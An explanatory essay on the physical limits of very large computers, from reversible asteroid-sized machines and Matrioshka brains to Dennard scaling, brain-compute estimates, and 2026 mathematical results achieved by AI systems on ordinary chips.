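Earley proved a limit on how fast the total speed of a computer can grow with its size. If A is the surface area and V the volume, then

ordinary computer: speed proportional to A

reversible computer: speed proportional to √(AV)

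Doubling a reversible computer's width thus gives the 5.7-fold gain expected from adiabatic loss. The limit applies to both ordinary and quantum computers if their surface can pass only a fixed amount of power per square metre. Earley (2021), in *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers*, found that communication between the parts of a molecular computer reduces this advantage, though a reversible machine can still gain more from size than an ordinary one.

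At the density of Merkle and colleagues' unbuilt molecular transistor, the asteroid would hold about 10^35 transistors with their wiring. Each could switch only about 2,000 times a second if the asteroid is to stay at 300 kelvin, but together they would make about 3 x 10^38 switches a second. That is ten million times the number of erasures the surface allows and, by de Garis's measure, equals the processing of 3 x 10^22 brains.

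Each simulated brain would think slowly, however. If updating a neuron required 100 switches in a row, it would take about 50 milliseconds, about 50 times longer than a real neuron needs. The operators could speed up some of the brains by turning off the rest. With one transistor in a million active, each active transistor could run a thousand times faster, but the asteroid would do only a thousandth as much work in total.

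This estimate also assumes almost perfect electrical insulation. If each transistor leaked one electron every four days at one volt, the machine would produce twice as much heat.

### Making the asteroid colder or thinner

Cooling the asteroid reduces the energy needed to erase a bit, but it reduces the heat the surface can radiate by much more. The erasure energy is proportional to the temperature T, while the radiated power is proportional to T^4, so the maximum number of erasures per second is proportional to T^3. At 30 kelvin the asteroid could erase only a thousandth as many bits per second as at 300 kelvin.

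At 4 kelvin, the temperature of many superconducting circuits, an asteroid-sized computer could radiate only about 1,400 watts. Cosmic rays would deposit roughly a kilowatt in it, and the traces of uranium, thorium and potassium in ordinary rock would add about another kilowatt. An unpurified asteroid would therefore be hard to keep at 4 kelvin, even with the computer turned off and a perfect sunshade. A refrigerator would not reduce the total energy used for each erasure.

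The same material would work better as a thin disc. At one millimetre thick, the disc would be about as wide as the Earth. It could radiate two million times as much heat as the solid ball and erase each bit once every four minutes instead of every 16 years. Reversible circuits could run about 1,400 times faster. But light would take 43 milliseconds to cross the disc, about 2,000 times longer than it takes to cross the ball. Folding the disc to bring its parts closer together would undo much of the benefit, because the folds would radiate heat onto each other.

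### Power, errors and materials

Cooling limits the solid asteroid more than power supply does. In the middle of the asteroid belt, it would intercept about 6 x 10^9 watts of sunlight, a tenth of what it could radiate at 300 kelvin. About 1,000 square kilometres of solar panels at 30 per cent efficiency could supply the rest, and so could fusion reactors using a few tonnes of fuel a year. The thin disc would need about 10^17 watts, so it would have to move much closer to the Sun.

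Radiation damage would add little heat at 300 kelvin, but it could destroy data. Most cosmic rays would stop in the outer few metres, where a single fast particle can disturb thousands of neighbouring atoms. The computer would have to store the pieces of each error-correcting code far enough apart that one particle could not damage too many. It would also need a way to return displaced atoms to their places inside a solid block.

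Switching errors are a greater threat to de Garis's speed. Correcting them produces heat, and at 10^55 switches a second, the computer's surface could shed that heat only if fewer than one switch in 5 x 10^23 went wrong. With the slow molecular transistors, it could shed the heat even if one switch in ten million went wrong.

Lower temperatures reduce thermal errors but also leave less power for correcting the errors that radiation and faulty programs cause. Sandberg worked out the temperature that allows the largest machine. In his example, with energy barriers of 0.6 eV and one non-thermal error per bit every million seconds, his formula gives about 480 kelvin. But the formula leaves out how often thermal jolts occur. Including ten trillion jolts a second, as for an atom in a crystal, lowers the best temperature to about 160 kelvin.

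De Garis counts an atom of any element as a bit. Stony asteroids are mostly oxygen, silicon, magnesium and iron, but Drexler's and Merkle's designs need carbon. Even carbon-rich meteorites are only a few per cent carbon by mass, so a diamond computer made from an asteroid of that composition would have less than a tenth of the 10^40 atoms, which is a small loss by the standards of his argument.

Construction would also produce heat. A self-copying factory that doubled at Drexler's rate could in principle grow from one kilogram to the mass of the asteroid in under six days. But if it released only 1 eV of heat for each atom it placed, it would produce 1.6 x 10^21 joules in total. A finished asteroid at 300 kelvin would need about 900 years to radiate that heat, so the builders would have to work on separate pieces spread out in space.

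### Gravity in larger machines

De Garis warns that gravity might cause problems for computers the size of moons or planets. In the 6.3-kilometre asteroid, the pressure at the centre would be only about an eighth of the air pressure on Earth. Sandberg calculates the pressure in a ball of density ρ and radius R as

P = 2πGρ²R² / 3

where G is the gravitational constant. He estimates that diamond's bonds would fail at about 1.6 x 10^11 pascals, or 1.6 million times atmospheric pressure, which limits a solid diamond ball to a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. That is larger than the Earth. A machine full of cooling pipes and moving parts would probably fail at a much smaller size. Sandberg suggests supporting larger machines by spinning them, giving their parts electric charges that repel one another, or shooting streams of magnetic pellets around inside them.

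Heat usually sets a tighter limit than gravity. By his formula, a solid ball that produces one watt per cubic metre and must stay below 600 kelvin can have a radius of at most 22 kilometres.

### Jupiter brains

Sandberg designed a planet-sized computer, or "Jupiter brain", named Zeus to show what the limits would mean for a complete machine. It is a nearly solid diamond ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. It uses reversible circuits at 4 kelvin and gets its power from fusion reactors outside a radiation shield. Its switches take about a picosecond to operate, a thousand times longer than de Garis's.

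Sandberg divides Zeus into processors 0.3 millimetres wide, small enough for a signal to cross in one step. Each connects to about 100 others, and one connection in a hundred is long-distance. The number of processors a ball can hold grows with the cube of its radius, but the volume of the long-distance wiring grows with the fourth power, because the wires also get longer. The wiring takes up more than 99.9 per cent of Zeus, and all the processors fit in a surface layer 1,350 metres thick. By the same formula, the wiring would take up a little under half of de Garis's asteroid, which leaves far less than one bit per atom.

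The layer has room for about 5 x 10^28 processors, though Sandberg's paper gives 5 x 10^37. Zeus can radiate only about 10^10 watts at 4 kelvin, less than the asteroid radiates at room temperature. Sandberg hoped for a million bits a second on each connection, but by his formula for signal energy, that power would support only about 70 unless Zeus recovered most of the signals' energy.

Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a swarm of separate machines made from the material of the solar system's planets and spread around the Sun at the Earth's distance. Uranos has far more surface for radiating heat than Zeus and can use far more sunlight, but signals take minutes to travel between its parts.

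| Machine | Width | Temperature | Bits erased a second | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Garis's asteroid | 6.3 km | 300 K | 2 x 10^31 | 21 microseconds |
| the same material as a disc | 12,900 km | 300 K | 4 x 10^37 | 43 milliseconds |
| Zeus | 18,000 km | 4 K | 3 x 10^32 | 60 milliseconds |
| Uranos | 300 million km | 395 K | 8 x 10^45 | 17 minutes |

### Matrioshka brains

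Uranos is a kind of Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of machines that captures most of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. Robert Bradbury extended it in the 1990s to a set of nested shells that he called a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on sunlight, and each shell farther out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Bradbury estimated in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a 1999 mailing-list post, that a single shell would use about 30 per cent of a star's energy and nested shells 80 to 90 per cent. He expected the nested shells to have at least a thousand trillion times the thinking capacity of the human population. The Sun could power fairly close to that many human brains at 20 watts each.

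Bradbury answered the objection that the shells would overheat one another in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, saying that each would radiate only outwards. He acknowledged that the outer shells would need more and more material for their radiators. A shell at half the temperature needs 16 times the area to radiate the same power. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) describes the outermost swarm as approaching the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, about 2.7 kelvin.

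Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, showed that the extra shells add nothing if the computers work at the Landauer limit. Suppose the star's surface has temperature T₀, an inner shell T₁ and an outer shell T₂. With ideal equipment, the inner shell erases bits at a rate of

C (1/T₁ - 1/T₀)

and the outer shell at a rate of

C (1/T₂ - 1/T₁)

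where C depends on the star's power. When the two rates are added, the terms with T₁ cancel and leave C (1/T₂ - 1/T₀), which is what the outer shell could do by itself. With less efficient equipment, an inner shell makes the total worse.

Bradbury's design makes more sense for computers that use much more energy than the Landauer limit. If each operation uses a fixed amount of energy at any temperature, each shell can use the star's power again before passing it on as heat. Wright calculates that five shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin could do work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output, while a single shell could not exceed the star's output. But the 10-kelvin shell would be more than 1,600 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so a signal would take almost three weeks to cross it.

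Larger shells also bring little benefit for their mass. Wright finds that the computing rate of a single shell at the Landauer limit grows only with the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the material raises the rate by about 20 per cent. A builder with too little material to surround the star would do best to put it as close to the star as the machines can tolerate, because the extra sunlight outweighs the higher temperature. In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, Bradbury also expected diminishing returns from size, because of signal delays.

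*Dyson Spheres* (2020) and *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) both calculate that a single shell using the Sun's light could perform about 10^47 operations a second at the Landauer limit. De Garis's 10^55 switches a second for one asteroid is a hundred million times higher. Reversible logic could in principle exceed the shell's rate if its errors were rare enough.

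These designs take manufacturing for granted. Sandberg assumes that the builders of Zeus have mature molecular nanotechnology and can collect carbon from the cores of giant planets or from stars. Bradbury described his main paper on Matrioshka brains as a collection of notes. Wright deliberately sets engineering aside and considers only what physics allows. He estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth. People have so far put about a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into orbit.

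## What ordinary chips delivered and what superhuman AI has needed

De Garis expected that by about 2020 memory would reach one bit per atom and nanotechnology would be well established. Neither forecast came true. But ordinary silicon chips became thousands of times more powerful, and by late 2026 AI systems running on them had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### Moore's law after 2001

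De Garis's date works only if the doublings of Moore's law come every year instead of every two years. In 2001, the finest lines on a memory chip were about 130 nanometres wide, or roughly 500 atoms. Lines one atom wide would fit about 250,000 times as many bits into the same area, which takes 18 doublings. Chip makers would have reached that density in 2019 at one doubling a year, but not until 2037 at one every two years. Each bit would also need to be only one atom deep.

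The finest lines on memory chips are now about 12 nanometres wide, or some 50 atoms. A bit takes about 200,000 atoms in the magnetic film of a hard disk and about 30 million in a flash chip. If the number of atoms per bit halved every two years, hard disks would reach one atom per bit in about 35 years and flash in about 50. The kind of nanotechnology de Garis had in mind is further behind. The Ottawa experiments, which built carbon structures with molecular tools in 2026, placed two atoms at a time.

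Moore's law did better in its original form, as a count of transistors. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, and Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion. That is one doubling every 1.9 years. But Blackwell is two large chips joined together, with about seven times the area of the Pentium 4, so transistors per square millimetre grew more slowly.

### Why clock speeds stalled

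Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained how to achieve this in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 70 per cent and lower the voltage V by the same proportion, its capacitance C falls to 70 per cent too. The switching energy, CV², then falls to 0.7³, or 34 per cent, and the chip can run faster without giving off more heat per square millimetre. If the voltage stays the same, the heat per square millimetre doubles at that higher speed.

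| After shrinking parts to 70% | Voltage also falls to 70% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| energy per switch | 34% | 70% |
| switches per second | 143% | 143% |
| heat per transistor | 49% | 100% |
| area per transistor | 49% | 49% |
| heat per square millimetre | 100% | 200% |

Engineers had to stop lowering the voltage this quickly because transistors leak. Random thermal motion always carries some electrons through a transistor that is off. At room temperature, changing the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold takes at least

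(kT/e) ln 10 = 0.026 volts x 2.3 ≈ 0.06 volts

where e is the charge of an electron. Each 60 millivolts that designers take off the voltage between "off" and "on" therefore multiplies the leakage by ten, unless they accept a weaker current when the transistor is on. Chips ran at about 1.2 volts in the mid-2000s and now run at about 0.7. Ten more generations of Dennard's rule would have lowered the voltage to about 0.03, far too little to turn a transistor properly on and off. Bits&Chips' *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny* reports on an experimental transistor that gets below the 60-millivolt limit, but ordinary chips still obey it.

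Clock speeds rose about sixtyfold between 1993 and 2004. In 2004, Intel sold a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second and cancelled a version planned for 4 billion. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 billion in short bursts. AI chips run at around 2 billion, slower than that Pentium. Their computing power comes from doing a huge number of calculations at once, and they save energy by using less precise numbers.

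### What "2 nanometres" means

Chip makers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, although the number no longer measures any part of the chip. In a "2-nanometre" process, which the Taiwanese company TSMC brought into volume production in late 2025, a transistor's gate is roughly 15 nanometres long. The centres of neighbouring gates are 45 to 50 nanometres apart, and those of the closest wires a little over 20. About 300 million transistors fit in a square millimetre, so each takes up about 3,300 square nanometres. A piece of silicon with that area and a depth of 50 nanometres contains about eight million atoms.

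Manufacturers have also started to stack circuits vertically. The memory beside an AI processor is a stack of about a dozen chips, with vertical wires running through them. Stacking logic is harder, because it has the same heat problem as de Garis's solid block. Huawei hopes to make up for its less advanced manufacturing by stacking logic circuits, but the research group Epoch AI does not expect Huawei's first AI chip of this kind before 2030.

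### How much energy ordinary chips can still save

A logic gate in a leading chip, together with the short wires it drives, has a capacitance of very roughly half a femtofarad (5 x 10^-16 farad). At 0.7 volts, switching it uses

CV² = 5 x 10^-16 x 0.7² ≈ 2.5 x 10^-16 joule

or about 85,000 times the Landauer limit. Reilly and Lloyd's estimate for a single transistor is about 35,000 times the limit, and Thornton's figure for silicon circuits is about a million. The amount of wiring each estimate includes probably explains part of the difference. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, *Landauer Limit and Reversible Computation*, call the capacitance of the wires "our main enemy".

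Ordinary chips cannot reach the Landauer limit, because their signals have to stand out from thermal noise. If a signal has energy E, noise flips it with a probability of roughly e^(-E/kT). A chip with 10^11 transistors that each switch 2 x 10^9 times a second performs about 6 x 10^28 switching operations in ten years. For the expected number of errors in that time to be no more than one, E must be about 66 kT, which is 95 times the Landauer limit.

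Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated that conventional processors could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. Their central estimate is about 200 times, or 4.7 x 10^15 calculations on four-bit numbers per joule. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) puts the remaining improvement for conventional chips at only about ten times. The Sandia figure covers the energy of the basic devices, while Ho and colleagues' covers complete calculations, so both could be right if designers can still save energy elsewhere in the processor.

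Frank and Edwards (2025) argue in *Industry perspective* that the industry's own roadmaps show diminishing returns. Frank works for Vaire, which would benefit if ordinary chips stopped improving. But even the most optimistic of these estimates allows only a thousandfold improvement, while de Garis needs a factor of 10^18 or more.

### The brain's computing power

De Garis allows 10^22 bits for one brain, but published estimates of what a computer would need to match a brain are usually much lower. The most thorough is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy that draws partly on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith measures computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications, on numbers with a movable decimal point.

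One of his methods starts from the signals that pass between neurons. About 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's connections each second, and imitating the effect of one might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Another method uses the brain's energy. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase at most

20 watts ÷ (3.0 x 10^-21 joule) ≈ 7 x 10^21 bits a second

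so if each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, since the brain might do some of its work without erasing information. He also compared parts of the brain, such as the retina, with artificial systems that do similar jobs, but gave the results less weight.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives a chance of under 10 per cent that a computer would need more than 10^21. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. For memory, he mentions a simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, in which storing the strengths of all the connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes. That is 8 x 10^16 bits, about 1/125,000 of what de Garis allows.

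Nvidia's H100 AI chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, so Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 1.2 million.

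| | Memory (bits) | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| one brain, de Garis | 10^22 | 10^16 bits a second |
| one brain, figures from Carlsmith | 8 x 10^16 | about 10^15 FLOP a second |
| one H100 | 6 x 10^11 | 10^15 FLOP a second |
| Colossus 2 | about 7 x 10^17 | 10^21 FLOP a second |

The memory figure for Colossus 2 is based on an assumed 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. Speeds measured in floating-point operations and in bit switches are not directly comparable, because one floating-point operation involves thousands of bit switches.

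Colossus 2 has the computing power of about a million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate, but by de Garis's memory estimate, simulating one brain would take more than 13,000 such data centres. AI's achievements suggest that de Garis's estimate was far too high, as he suspected it might be.

A computer also has to acquire the abilities of a brain. AI developers give it these abilities through training, in which a program adjusts the strengths of an artificial network's connections until the network performs well on a vast number of examples. Training takes far more computing than using the finished system. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites needed about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but a billion times as many to train.

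The largest training run Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. A brain working at 10^15 FLOP a second would perform about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, so the run used some 500 times as much computing. This comparison slightly overstates how efficiently the brain learns, because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. At full speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six days.

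### Famous problems solved on silicon

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster algorithms for two problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The APSP problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades without a substantial improvement, many researchers had assumed that neither exponent could be lowered. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

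Computer scientists already knew how to reduce both problems to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only a few entries of the answer matter. Fast multiplication methods also spend time computing the others. Claude's algorithm takes a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the steps that serve only the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed. The gain has little practical use so far, since for a billion numbers the lower exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, ignoring overhead. It matters for theory because it shows that the old limits were not real.

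A month later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) gives an account in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

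A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis and not a subtly different statement, and several independently written programs had checked the reasoning.

OpenAI has published more about the computing behind another result. In September 2026, its AI system proved that under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 copies of the model worked together and found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. They produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), or about 40 a second for each copy. The company put the cost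 in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. They reached that level with chips that store a bit in millions of atoms, switch in trillionths of a second and turn nearly all their electricity into heat. AI developers also managed without the molecular tools for studying the brain that de Garis was counting on.

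### What AI's success implies for exotic hardware

None of this makes de Garis's hardware more feasible. A correct proof shows that existing chips were powerful enough to find it, but it has no bearing on whether an atom can switch every femtosecond or an asteroid-sized computer can run without overheating.

Superhuman AI may well help develop the missing hardware, for example by designing molecular tools or better reversible circuits. A supporter of de Garis could go further and argue that it will invent that hardware. But someone has to build a molecular tool and test it in a laboratory, which takes time and equipment, whereas a computer can check a proof by itself. Better designs also cannot remove the limits set by the speed of light or the heat a surface can radiate.

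The exotic hardware still matters for de Garis's largest numbers. If Colossus 2 uses about a gigawatt, a computer 10^18 times as powerful, made from ordinary chips that had become 200 times more efficient, would need 5 x 10^24 watts, or more than 1 per cent of the Sun's output. Without reversible computing, machines can surpass people in some fields but could hardly become trillions of trillions of times more powerful.

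### Whether more computing brings more intelligence

The case for expecting more intelligence from more computing rests mainly on the past decade. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the models have become far more capable. Since August 2024, the record for the most powerful single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

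Researchers have also measured the relationship. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the computing C used to train it grows, provided the model and its training data grow too:

error ∝ C^(-0.05)

Ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes a million times as much. If the formula held that far, 10^18 times as much computing would reduce the error only to an eighth.

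Even a small improvement in accuracy can greatly expand what a system can do. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed more than a third of the time. More computing power also lets developers run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI used nearly 100 copies for an easier problem about fluids without friction, then about 10,000 for Navier-Stokes.

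Sceptics reply that other things, such as data, may run out first. A program can generate its own data when it can check its own work, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did by playing about five million games of Go against itself. The proof checker Lean provides a similar automatic check for mathematics. Medicine and politics have no comparable check, and faster computers would not shorten clinical trials.

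Good methods matter as well as computing power. Carlsmith repeatedly says that his estimates assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create". The 3SUM result supports him, because its main ingredients had been in print for more than 40 years but researchers lacked a way to combine them. Human guidance also helped. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. So experts may still add a good deal on the hardest problems, but AI can now solve many others without them. More computing may also produce better methods, since AI found the new combination for 3SUM.

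Some problems may be too hard for any amount of computing. One example is deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that no known method is much better in the worst case than trying all 2^n combinations. Each extra variable then doubles the work, so a computer a trillion trillion times faster could handle only about 80 more variables in the same time. Many formulas that come up in practice are much easier than the worst case. Nobody has proved that a fast general method is impossible, and the two assumptions overturned in October had seemed just as secure as the assumption that none exists.
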